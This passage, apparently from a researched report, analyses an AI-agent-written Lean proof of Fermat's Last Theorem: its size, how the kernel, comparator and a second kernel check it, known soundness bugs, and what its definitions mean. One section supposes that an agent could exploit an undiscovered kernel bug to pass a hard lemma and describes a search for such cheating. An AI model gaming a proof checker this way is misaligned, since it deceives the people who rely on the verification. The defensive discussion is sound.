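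A better count would compare the statements after Lean has processed them, rather than their text. Lean ignores variable names when it compares statements, so this count would identify the `n` and `m` versions of `twice_eq` as duplicates. It would still miss lemmas that agents stated in different but equivalent ways, such as `twice n = 2 * n` and `twice n = n * 2`.

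## Size compared with Mathlib and other large formal proofs

Anthropic describes the proof as over five times the size of Mathlib in its blog post announcing it, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. This is correct for lines of code. By number of results, the proof is two or three times the size of Mathlib. If one counts only the theorems that agents could import into one another's proofs, Mathlib is about six times larger.

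### Testing "over five times Mathlib"

The version of Mathlib in *Lean Census* has 2,358,000 lines and 254,173 declarations, meaning the theorems, definitions, instances and types that its contributors wrote. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, counted about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in the version of 7 October. Combined with the totals for the Fermat code, these figures give several different ratios:

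| Measure | Fermat code | Mathlib | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines | 13 million | 2.36 million | 5.5 |
| Lines without generated boilerplate | 10.5 million | 2.36 million | 4.5 |
| Lines without boilerplate or verbatim copies (estimate) | 8 to 9.5 million | 2.36 million | 3.4 to 4 |
| Named results, against all of Mathlib's declarations | 562,500 | 254,000 | 2.2 |
| Named results, against Mathlib's theorems and lemmas | 562,500 | 182,000 | 3.1 |
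| Theorems with their own card, against Mathlib's theorems and lemmas | 29,511 | 182,000 | 0.16 |

A line count treats settings, comments and proof steps equally. Without the generated settings, the ratio of the Fermat code to Mathlib drops to 4.5. Leaving out comments would raise it again, though probably not by much, because Mathlib's total appears to include its documentation and the Fermat code has almost no comments.

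The ratio of 2.2 compares the theorems and helper lemmas in the Fermat code with all 254,000 of Mathlib's declarations, which include definitions, instances and types. Counting only theorems and lemmas in both raises the ratio to 3.1, but repeated statements in the Fermat code inflate it. Without the repeats, the Fermat code has about 350,000 results, 1.9 times as many as Mathlib.

The ratio of the Fermat code to Mathlib is higher for lines than for results because each Fermat result takes more code. The Fermat code has about 19 lines per result, not counting boilerplate. Mathlib has 13 lines per theorem, even when the lines for definitions and documentation are included.

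Most of the Fermat results are also helper lemmas. The 29,511 theorems with their own cards are the closest equivalent to Mathlib's theorems, and Mathlib has about six times as many.

No count reflects how general a theorem is. Mathlib's theorem `two_mul` holds for natural numbers, real numbers, polynomials and many other systems, but it counts as one theorem, and so does each special case of a deep theorem that the agents proved.

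The ratios also don't reflect the Fermat proof's reliance on Mathlib. Nobody has published how much of Mathlib it uses, but *FormaTheoria* gives a count for the Bender–Suzuki theorem, a result about finite groups. That proof needs 30,298 declarations from the project's own code and about 44,600 from Mathlib. A project's line count can therefore leave out most of the declarations its main theorem depends on.

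Five and a half times Mathlib is the relevant figure for someone who has to store or compile the code, but it is far too high as a measure of mathematical content.

### Other large formal proofs

Mathlib is a general library, so formal proofs of single theorems are in some ways a closer comparison. Until recently people wrote all the large ones:

- The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.
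- The odd order theorem concerns finite groups with an odd number of elements. They are all solvable, which means roughly that one can take them apart into cyclic pieces.
- The Kepler conjecture is the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Flyspeck is the project that formalized its proof.
- The Liquid Tensor Experiment formalized a recent research theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze.

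In 2026 AI agents began to write formal proofs on this scale, and then far larger ones. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the smaller ones, in which agents formalized one component of the proof of MIP\*=RE. That theorem is about what a computer can verify by questioning two parties who share quantum entanglement. The company Axiom Math has since released two much larger formalizations, which it describes in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) and *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

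In the table below, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), HOL Light and Isabelle are proof assistants. A dash means that none of the sources named here gives the figure.

| Formalization | Date | System | Written by | Lines | Lines per source page | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 2005 | Rocq | People | – | – | – |
| Odd order theorem | 2012 | Rocq | People | 40,549 (about 150,000 with libraries) | 173 | *FormaTheoria* |
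| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | 2014 | HOL Light and Isabelle | People | about 500,000 | about 2,000 | *FormaTheoria*, Bailey |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 2022 | Lean | People | about 90,000 | – | *FormaTheoria* |
| Imperial project (Fermat) | since 2024 | Lean | People | – | – | – |
| MIP\*=RE component | 2026 | Lean | AI agents under human supervision | 126,367 | about 1,300 | Lu and colleagues |
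| Odd order theorem | 2026 | Lean | AI agents | 626,021 | about 2,500 | *FormaTheoria* |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Aug 2026 | Lean | AI agents | about 13 million | 4,300 to 6,500 | Anthropic |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2026 | Lean | AI agents guided by mathematicians | about 2.8 million | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Oct 2026 | Lean | AI agents directed by engineers and mathematicians | about 43.1 million | about 2,900 | Axiom |
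| Stacks Project | Nov 2026 | Lean | AI agents | about 16 million | about 2,100 | Axiom |

These figures allow order-of-magnitude comparisons at most. Projects differ in whether they count comments, supporting libraries and unused code, and the page counts are even rougher. For the Kepler conjecture, the figure of 2,000 lines per page comes from dividing the line count by the 250 pages of notes that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson wrote in 1998. But their proof also relied on three gigabytes of computer code and data, and Flyspeck followed a revised plan.

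The Imperial project cannot yet be compared by size, because it is unfinished and aims at a different endpoint. The written plan for its initial phase is 86 pages long, according to Anthropic.

The largest entry is Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the indivisible pieces that make up all finite groups, and the classification lists them all, as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, which total some 15,000 pages according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* (1985).

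Axiom's agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports 2.05 million declarations. The code is about 3.3 times as long as Anthropic's and 18 times as long as Mathlib. Anthropic had called its proof the largest Lean proof ever constructed, and Bailey agreed. Axiom's overtook it on 26 October, just over seven weeks after the release of Anthropic's proof.

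The figure of 2,900 lines per page for the classification is based on the 15,000 pages, which Axiom's agents did not simply transcribe. They started from existing formalizations, as Fountoulakis and colleagues note, and for one step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, they used a different argument to avoid a problem in a published one. The comparison is more straightforward for the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Axiom formalized in full. It has about 7,500 pages, and its Lean version has about 16 million lines. That is also longer than the Fermat code, although the Stacks Project is a library and not a proof of one theorem.

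Some machine-written proofs are much smaller. Lu and colleagues formalized a proof of about a hundred pages in 126,367 lines, all written by agents. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that an AI called Gauss formalized the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions in just over 200,000 lines. These theorems have shorter proofs than Fermat's, but Lu and colleagues' code is probably also shorter because they had their agents go back over the whole repository, merging duplicate constructions and deleting abandoned attempts. The Fermat agents had no equivalent stage, and nobody could edit their accepted cards.

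### The de Bruijn factor

The usual way to compare a formal proof with its source is the de Bruijn factor, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. It is the length of the formal text divided by the length of the informal text:

de Bruijn factor = formal length ÷ informal length

Lean code is measured in lines and mathematics papers in pages, so to compare them, the calculations here assume 40 lines per printed page. A different assumption would change all the factors in proportion.

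Wiles's paper has 129 pages, or about 5,160 lines. The factor for the whole Fermat code is then:

13,000,000 ÷ 5,160 ≈ 2,500

Comparing the length of the Lean proof with that of Wiles's proof suggests that the agents wrote 2,500 lines of Lean for every line Wiles wrote, or about 100,000 lines for each of his pages. The comparison is misleading because the Lean code also proves theorems that Wiles could cite.

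One of these is the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. On the fifth day of the run, an agent was still working out why a certain space of functions is finite-dimensional, which is part of the analysis behind that theorem. Xena mentions that the code also includes Fontaine theory, which the proof uses to study certain deformations of Galois representations, and part of Mazur's work on the Eisenstein ideal. All this material makes the formal proof longer but does not add to the 129 pages.

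The Poincaré formalization has a more extreme case. Zhang and colleagues followed a monograph by John Morgan and Gang Tian, which uses an opening footnote to invoke the classical result that three-dimensional spaces of the relevant kind have a smooth structure. Proving this in Lean, with supporting theory, took about 650,000 lines. If the footnote has five lines, its de Bruijn factor is 130,000. The factor is so large only because the monograph doesn't include the proof of the result. By the team's AI-assisted classification, background and shared theory make up 48% of their code.

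A better denominator for Fermat is the 2,000 to 3,000 pages that Buzzard estimated for the full proof with everything it depends on. This is 80,000 to 120,000 lines, which gives:

13,000,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 110

13,000,000 ÷ 80,000 ≈ 160

Without the boilerplate, the factor is about 90 to 130, which is still large. So most of the apparent expansion from Wiles's paper to the Lean code comes from the literature the paper relies on.

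The agents may have formalized fewer pages than Buzzard estimated, because Mathlib already had some of the material and they needed many of the theorems only in part. If the true figure were 1,000 pages, the factor would be 325. Anthropic lists the main theorems that the agents proved, but not how many pages of literature they formalized.

The number of lines per page depends on which pages one counts, even when a project keeps careful records. The *FormaTheoria* agents consulted 1,037 pages in 15 books and papers, so their 994,000 lines come to about 960 per page. But they used some of those books only for background. The sections that follow the two main books have 687,133 lines for 276 pages, or about 2,500 per page. These two ratios correspond to de Bruijn factors of 24 and 62.

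Given this uncertainty, the Fermat code is not an outlier among machine-written Lean. Without boilerplate, it has 3,500 to 5,250 lines per page, compared with about 2,900 for Axiom's classification, 2,100 for its Stacks Project and 2,500 for the FormaTheoria odd order proof. It may be somewhat wordier than the others, but the page counts could easily account for a difference of less than a factor of three. It seems to be so large mainly because the proof rests on a great deal of literature and because agents in 2026 generally write thousands of lines of Lean per page.

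### The odd order theorem in Rocq and in Lean

The projects in the table differ in subject, which makes it harder to tell how much longer machine-written proofs are than human-written ones. The odd order theorem offers the best available comparison because it has both human-written and machine-written proofs based on the same sources.

Walter Feit and John Thompson's original proof has 255 pages. Later authors reworked it into two books, one by Helmut Bender and George Glauberman and one by Thomas Peterfalvi. Georges Gonthier and collaborators formalized this later version in Rocq, announcing the result in September 2012. The FormaTheoria agents used the same books for their Lean version, and both formalizations keep the books' division into sections. The researchers could therefore compare them section by section:

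| | Rocq, written by people | Lean, written by agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the whole proof | 34 | 537 | 16 |
| Lines in the whole proof | 40,549 | 626,021 | 15 |
| Lines for Bender and Glauberman's sections | 20,314 | 203,328 | 10 |
| Lines for Peterfalvi's sections | 18,849 | 369,722 | 20 |
| Lines per page of the two books | 173 | about 2,500 | 15 |

The Lean version is longer in 30 of the 31 sections, so no single section accounts for the difference. The de Bruijn factor is about 4 for the Rocq version and about 63 for the Lean version.

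The line counts don't show that an AI needs fifteen lines where a person needs one. *FormaTheoria* gives four reasons not to read them as a measure of effort or quality.

The two projects started from different libraries. The Rocq proof builds on Mathematical Components, whose finite group theory Gonthier's collaborators developed largely for this proof. Some of what the Rocq team counted as library code therefore counts as project code in Lean. Outside the sections the two proofs share, the Lean proof has 52,971 lines and the Rocq proof has 1,386.

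This can't be the whole explanation. The Rocq version has about 150,000 lines, including all its supporting libraries. The Lean version is still four times as long, not counting the code it uses from Mathlib.

The proof languages also differ. The Rocq team wrote in SSReflect, a language designed for concise proofs, so one line of it may correspond to several lines of Lean. The researchers have not measured how much this affects the comparison.

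Agents may also write more code than the mathematics requires, by adding helper lemmas or missing chances to simplify. In one of Peterfalvi's sections, the Lean version has eighty times as many declarations as the Rocq version, though in five other sections it has fewer. Readers cannot tell from a line count how much code a later editor could remove without breaking the proof.

The last reason is that code volume doesn't measure the work involved. The Rocq project took six years, while the FormaTheoria agents finished the much longer Lean version, along with several other theorems, in about seven months. A longer proof is also not necessarily worse.

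The two proofs also differ in their mathematics. For one of the main ingredients, the agents proved a theorem of Glauberman, while the Rocq team proved a related theorem of Lluís Puig. The agents also used complex numbers and real analysis, while the Rocq team kept to algebraic numbers and needed no analysis. More importantly, the proofs differ in author, language and library. Isolating the effect of having an AI write the code would require a human-written Lean proof built on the same version of Mathlib.

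The agents' approach may have affected the length of the Lean code, judging by two eight-page sections, the opening section of Bender and Glauberman's book and the ninth section of Peterfalvi's. The Rocq team used 1,334 lines for Bender and Glauberman's section and 2,230 for Peterfalvi's, less than twice as many. The Lean proof uses 4,009 and 73,314, more than eighteen times as many. If the mathematics alone determined the length, the ratio should be similar in both formalizations. Mathlib may have covered more of Bender and Glauberman's section, but the way the agents broke up Peterfalvi's argument probably contributed as well.

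The odd order figures allow a rough estimate of how long a human-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be. Dividing 13 million lines by the ratios for the two books gives between 660,000 and 1.3 million lines. Alternatively, 2,000 to 3,000 pages at the Rocq team's 173 lines per page come to between 350,000 and 520,000 lines, although people would probably need more in Lean. These estimates are very uncertain, because the FormaTheoria researchers found no stable conversion factor between the two formalizations, with ratios for single sections ranging from 0.2 to 35. Still, people would probably have needed at least several hundred thousand lines to prove the theorem down to the axioms, which would make it one of the longest formal proofs written by hand.

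## How the proof is checked without being read

Lean's kernel checks every step in the 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them to know that the theorem is proved. A person does have to read the statement of the final theorem, to see that it matches Fermat's claim, and the list of axioms the proof uses, to see that it doesn't assume the hard part.

The statement takes about four lines and involves only natural numbers, addition, powers and comparisons. The axiom list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The list would also show whether the proof was unfinished, because Lean records any use of `sorry` as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, which appears in the final theorem's list even if the gap is thousands of theorems below it.

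Wrong definitions elsewhere in the code don't make the proof invalid. If an agent defined modular curves incorrectly but the theorems about them still lead to the final statement, the proof holds and merely uses a misleading name.

All this assumes that Lean has checked the proof as a whole, that the statement it checked is the one people read, and that the proof doesn't rely on a bug in the kernel.

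### From accepted cards to a single build

Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately and relied on its own records to connect them, so Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform on the morning after the run ended. An agent had described the plan the night before in a message that Anthropic published. Each proof's type had to match its card, and the proof could use no axioms beyond the standard three and the statements of its declared children (the cards it imports). The dependency graph also had to have no cycles and be "grounded", which presumably means that every chain of dependencies ends in a card with no children.

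Those conditions are enough to prove the final theorem. Cards with no children are proved outright, so cards that depend only on those are proved too, and so on up the tree to the final theorem. But this argument relies on the team's own scripts to match the types and trace the graph, and a mistake in a script could hide a gap.

The single Lean project that the team built a day later removes this weakness, because Lean itself follows the links between theorems. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms.

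The same build also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's. Mathlib's statement requires a, b and c to be non-zero, while Anthropic's requires them to be positive. These conditions are equivalent for natural numbers, so the derivation is easy. It lets anyone who distrusts Anthropic's wording rely on a version that Mathlib's contributors wrote and reviewed for their own purposes.

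### Comparing the statement with a trusted copy

A reader of the final statement in Anthropic's repository could still, in principle, be misled, because Lean lets authors introduce their own names and notation, and a line that looks familiar can mean something else. The comparator tool guards against this. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, originally wrote it to judge AI-written proofs in a mathematics competition.

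According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the person doing the checking supplies a trusted reference file, called the challenge, in which the theorem ends in `sorry`. The file under test is called the solution. Here is a small example, using the definition of `twice` from earlier:

```lean
-- the challenge, which the checker trusts
import Mathlib
def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n
theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by sorry
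```

```lean
-- the solution, which somebody else supplies
import Mathlib
def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := 2 * n
theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by rfl
```

The two theorem statements look identical and the solution compiles, but it changes the definition of `twice` in a way that makes the theorem trivial. The comparator rejects this solution because it compares every definition the statement uses, as well as the statement itself. If a solution passes this comparison, the comparator then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the whole solution through the kernel again.

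A second kernel check matters because Lean can execute programs while it compiles a file. Commands such as `rw` are programs like this, and authors can write their own. A malicious one could tamper with the running copy of Lean so that it records a theorem the kernel never properly checked. The comparator therefore compiles the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the solution's programs can change. It then exports the finished proof as data and gives it to a fresh kernel.

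A Lean bug illustrates the benefit. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so the comparator was not affected. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July 2026 (Lean, 2026).

For Fermat, the reference file imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Anthropic's code can change the meaning of its symbols. The comparator found that the two statements matched and that the proof used no other axioms, and the kernel accepted the entire proof. According to the companion document, the matched statement was the elementary one that the team had fixed in advance, and the build derived Mathlib's version from it. Anthropic's blog post less precisely describes this as a match with Mathlib's own statement.

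The comparator's guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and the kernel is correct. The person running the comparator must also be able to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, since that could have altered the challenge.

### A second kernel and a second person

To avoid depending on one kernel, Anthropic also ran the proof through nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel written in Rust. A commenter in jlebar's Hacker News thread says nanoda is about 5,000 lines long. The two kernels are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both is more trustworthy.

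nanoda accepted every declaration. Anthropic had modified it to run faster, with two small patches that it has published and that it says leave the typing rules unchanged. Strictly speaking, then, the program that accepted the proof was a modified nanoda. Anyone worried by this can read the patches, which is a much smaller job than reading the proof.

Buzzard compiled the code and ran the comparator himself, and reported on Xena that "it checks out". His check is valuable because he knows both the mathematics and Lean and doesn't work for Anthropic. It was not fully independent, though, because he used a large machine that Anthropic gave him access to. He doesn't mention running nanoda, the second kernel, so his post confirms only the comparator's result.

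### A false proof that fits in the margin

On 9 September, five days after Anthropic's release, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean “proof” of the same theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the “proof” exploits a bug the company found while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review.

The trick uses `native_decide`, a command that proves a statement by compiling a calculation into machine code, running it and accepting the result as an axiom. This can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

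The compiler mishandled a function that extracts part of a text string. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, far past the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire string. One could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty and by native evaluation that it contained text. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

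The bug affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in 4.34.0-rc1. Anthropic's team moved its code from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 after the run, so the released proof was probably built with an affected version.

That doesn't cast doubt on the proof, because the trick shows up in the list of axioms a theorem depends on. When Trail of Bits asked Lean for the axioms behind its false theorem, the list contained the standard three and a fourth that `native_decide` had added. Anthropic's build would have failed on that fourth axiom, and the comparator would have rejected it. The second kernel doesn't protect against this trick, because a kernel takes axioms as given and checks what follows from them, so both kernels could accept a false theorem derived from a false axiom.

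### Bugs in the kernels themselves

A more worrying case came in July, when Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. According to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, both Lean and nanoda accepted the proof, although it was wrong.

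*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated type definitions. nanoda checked that part, but it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression. Kumar's file put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel skipped the check. nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but the copy used was a week old.

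Lean (2026) fixed the kernel in version 4.32.2, on 28 July, and warned that the comparator alone would not have caught the exploit. Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August, list several more kernel fixes, including one for another bug that could have made the comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

The agents' Fermat proofs originally compiled under Lean 4.30, so the team's rebuilds on 18 and 19 August probably used a kernel that still had these faults. But Anthropic ran the comparator and nanoda on the released files, which appear to be the 4.33 version. If so, these later checks used a repaired kernel and should count for more than the August rebuilds.

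Nobody can rule out an undiscovered bug in Lean. In the thread that jlebar started, one commenter argues that this matters more when an AI wrote the proof, because a mathematician is unlikely to look for such a bug and an AI agent might. The truth of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't rule out an exploit, since an exploit can "prove" true statements as easily as false ones. An agent could have used one to get past a single difficult lemma and proved the rest legitimately.

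Buzzard looked for this kind of cheating, according to The Next Web. He asked an AI agent to flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines. He inspected them and found that they defined a convenience tactic, a command that makes proofs easier to write.

Lean normally checks code before it reaches the kernel, and that check would have caught Kumar's faulty expression. Kumar needed a custom program to get around it, and the agent's search should find that kind of code. But the search is only as reliable as the agent that ran it, and it would miss an exploit that works through ordinary definitions and proofs.

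The Next Web also reports Buzzard as saying that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness issues in the version that Anthropic used. Another commenter in the thread quotes a postmortem of 24 August, which suggests that OpenAI's models had found such issues earlier, so Anthropic's version presumably already included the fixes. Buzzard thinks a hack is extremely unlikely because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs.

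That seems right, because a hidden exploit would have had to fool both a recently repaired kernel and a separately written one, probably without any custom program to help it. Whether any false Lean proof could escape notice is less settled. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager on whether one will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. Kumar's false proof did not, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

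### When the statement needs its own definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check in this way than many research theorems, because its statement uses only concepts that Lean and Mathlib already define.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten-proofs, a repository in which OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten research results in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB. A person has to read only the statements, about 0.26% of the code. For Fermat the share is far smaller, roughly four lines in 13 million.

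The ten-proofs statements include 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions that support them. Every file imports Mathlib, but OpenAI's files define many of the central notions themselves. The statement about the closest vector problem, a question about how hard a certain computation is, has 40 such definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. If the definition of NP is wrong, the comparator won't detect the error, because the reference file contains the same definition.

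The amount varies by theorem. Two of the statements, one about Ramsey numbers and one about groups, need only three local definitions each. The statement of a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about recovering certain infinite groups from algebras built from them, has 22 definitions in 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read the file in an afternoon. But certifying that it matches what Connes meant could take days and would require a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently.

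A critic publicly disputed that counterexample, claiming that its groups fail a condition the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi found the condition in the formal statement, with its standard definition, but still treat the dispute as unresolved. If they are right about the definition, the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy the condition, so this criticism fails. Their broader point still holds, because one of the other definitions could be wrong.

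Human-written formalizations can have the same problem. Kallel and El Louadi cite a criticism of Flyspeck's statement of the Kepler conjecture, which bounds the density of spheres inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In the formal version, the constant c may depend on the arrangement of the spheres, but the critic says a single c should work for all arrangements. The two versions differ only in the order of the phrases "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant", and the kernel cannot determine which order the mathematicians intended.

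Even better software can't fully check whether a formal statement captures an informal question, because the check needs a formal version of the question, and somebody has to judge whether that version is right. For Fermat's Last Theorem, almost anyone who remembers school algebra can make that judgement. But anyone who wants to cite an intermediate theorem is in the same position as a reader of the Connes file, because they have to judge whether the agents' own definitions are right.

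## Whether a mathematician can read it

A mathematician might open the code to follow the overall argument, to learn what an intermediate theorem says, or to check a proof line by line. Nobody will read all of it. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, 13 million lines would take about 18 years of working days. Reading only the statements of the 29,511 theorems, at five minutes each, would take more than a year. Readers will have to choose parts, and some parts are much easier to read than others.

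### The overall argument

The code follows the 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, so a number theorist who knows that text will know the plan. Only exponent 4 and the odd prime exponents need a proof, because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of one of them. For example, a solution for exponent 15 gives a solution for exponent 5, since a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵. Mathlib already has a proof for exponent 4.

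Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for an odd prime p. After some rearranging of a, b and c, the Frey curve is y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The prime factors of its discriminant are the primes at which the curve degenerates. In simplest form the discriminant equals (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so the exponent of every odd prime in its factorization is a multiple of p. This is very unusual for an elliptic curve, and the proof later uses it to apply Ribet's theorem.

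The next step concerns the points on the curve that give zero when p copies of the same point are added together using the curve's addition rule. There are p² of these points, and their coordinates are algebraic numbers. The mod p Galois representation describes how the symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points. The representation is reducible if there is a subgroup of p points that every symmetry maps to itself. Mazur's work shows that the Frey curve has no such subgroup, so its representation is irreducible.

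The proof that the curve is modular starts with the same kind of representation at the prime 3. The possible symmetries there form a group of 48 elements, which is solvable, meaning that it can be built up from commutative groups. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem therefore gives a modular form that matches the mod 3 representation. Modularity lifting then extends the match to the whole curve. The ring R describes every suitable way of extending the representation, and the ring T describes the extensions that come from modular forms. If R = T, every suitable extension comes from a modular form, including the one that belongs to the curve.

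Lifting at 3 fails if the mod 3 representation is reducible or close to it. Wiles solved this with the 3–5 switch, which uses a second elliptic curve with the same mod 5 representation and a mod 3 representation that avoids the problem. The argument at 3 shows that the second curve is modular, so the shared mod 5 representation comes from a modular form. Lifting at 5 then shows that the original curve is modular too.

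The modular form for the Frey curve has a level equal to the product of the primes that divide abc. Ribet's theorem removes every odd prime from the level, because the exponent of each one in the discriminant is a multiple of p. The prime 2 stays because the 2⁸ in the formula keeps its exponent from being a multiple of p. That leaves a form of weight 2 and level 2. The number of independent forms of this kind equals the number of holes in a certain surface, and at level 2 that surface is a sphere, which has no holes. So neither the form nor the solution to Fermat's equation exists.

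### Which exponents the Mazur step covers

The limit of p ≥ 17 that Buzzard noted on Xena comes from how Mazur's argument works. Claude went through that argument in reasoning that Anthropic published.

If the representation were reducible, the Frey curve or a closely related curve would have a rational point of order p. That would give a point on a modular curve, a curve whose points each stand for an elliptic curve with some extra structure. This modular curve has two special points called cusps, and the difference between them defines an element of a related group. Mazur's argument shows that a rational point of order p would force this element to be zero. But the order of the element is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, so there is a contradiction whenever that numerator is greater than 1:

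| Prime p | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p − 1)/12 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Order of the element | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The argument therefore works for 11 and for every prime from 17 up, but not for 5, 7 or 13.

The smaller exponents come from an older method. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for regular primes, those for which a certain failure of unique factorization does not block the argument. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) formalized that case in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*. Their main obstacle was Kummer's lemma. Its modern proof uses class field theory, a large body of number theory, so they chose a different proof that was easier to formalize. Their theorem covers every odd prime below 37, so the two methods overlap at 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31, and together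 cover every exponent.

A specialist can identify the argument behind a finished part of the code. During the run, a human reviewer noticed that the code follows Mazur's 1977 paper on points of finite order, not the 1978 paper that Claude believed people usually cite for the Frey curve. Claude, which had written the code, agreed after rereading the statements.

### What "modular" means in the code

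Reading an intermediate theorem is harder, because one also has to read the definitions in its statement. The most useful study of these is by Asher, who compared selected statements with the papers they come from. One of the main examples is the definition of a modular elliptic curve. It has three parts, here with explanatory comments added:

```lean
def IsModularModelOfLevel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
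  -- the equation W is modular at level N if
  ∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2,  -- some form f of weight 2, level N
    f.IsNormalizedEigenform ∧                      -- is a normalized eigenform, and
    ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → W.IsGoodPrimeFor p →        -- at each prime p of good reduction
      ¬ p ∣ N →                                    -- that does not divide N,
      ModularFormClass.qCoeff f p                  -- the coefficient of f
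        = (W.apOfModel p : ℂ)                      -- equals the trace of the curve

def IsModularModel (W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ) : Prop :=
  -- the equation W is modular if
  ∃ N : ℕ, 0 < N ∧ W.IsModularModelOfLevel N       -- this holds at some level N

def IsModular (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : Prop :=
  -- the curve E is modular if
  ∃ W : WeierstrassCurve ℤ,                        -- some whole-number equation
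    W.IsIntegralModelOf E ∧ W.IsModularModel       -- for E has this property
```

The trace at p is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve modulo p, including one point at infinity. An example is the curve y² + y = x³ − x², which matches a form of level 11. One can write the form as an infinite product:

q(1 − q)²(1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q²²)² ⋯ = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − ⋯

Counting points modulo the first few primes gives:

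| p | Points modulo p | p + 1 − points | Coefficient of qᵖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

`IsModular` requires this agreement at every prime except the finitely many that divide the level or at which the curve degenerates.

Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve E geometrically, listing three properties that they state are equivalent. The easiest to picture is that there is a non-constant map, with rational coefficients, from the modular curve X₀(N) to E. Here N is the conductor of E, a number that measures where and how badly E degenerates. In each of the other two, E is isogenous to a geometric object built from a modular form, meaning roughly that E and the object are the same up to a finite number of points.

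Number theorists know that the coefficient and geometric versions agree, and many textbooks use the coefficient version as their definition, but the proof is substantial. One standard argument builds a geometric object from the form, shows that its traces match the coefficients, and uses a theorem of Gerd Faltings to conclude that two objects with the same traces are isogenous. Asher did not find a Lean theorem connecting the two versions. Anyone who takes `IsModular` from this code and wants a map from X₀(N) to their curve would have to supply the connection.

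This doesn't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, because the rest of the proof uses the coefficients. But it does change the meaning of the modularity theorem, and a reader couldn't guess that from the name `IsModular`.

Asher found a similar gap in `FreyPackage.ModularRepOfLevel`, the code's definition of a modular mod p representation. In the paper, the representation must be the same as one from a modular form, but in Lean, the form's coefficients only have to agree with the curve's traces modulo a maximal ideal above p, a generalization of ordinary agreement modulo p. Showing that the representations match when these numbers do takes a further argument, which the audit did not establish in Lean.

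### The same kind of definition in Mathlib

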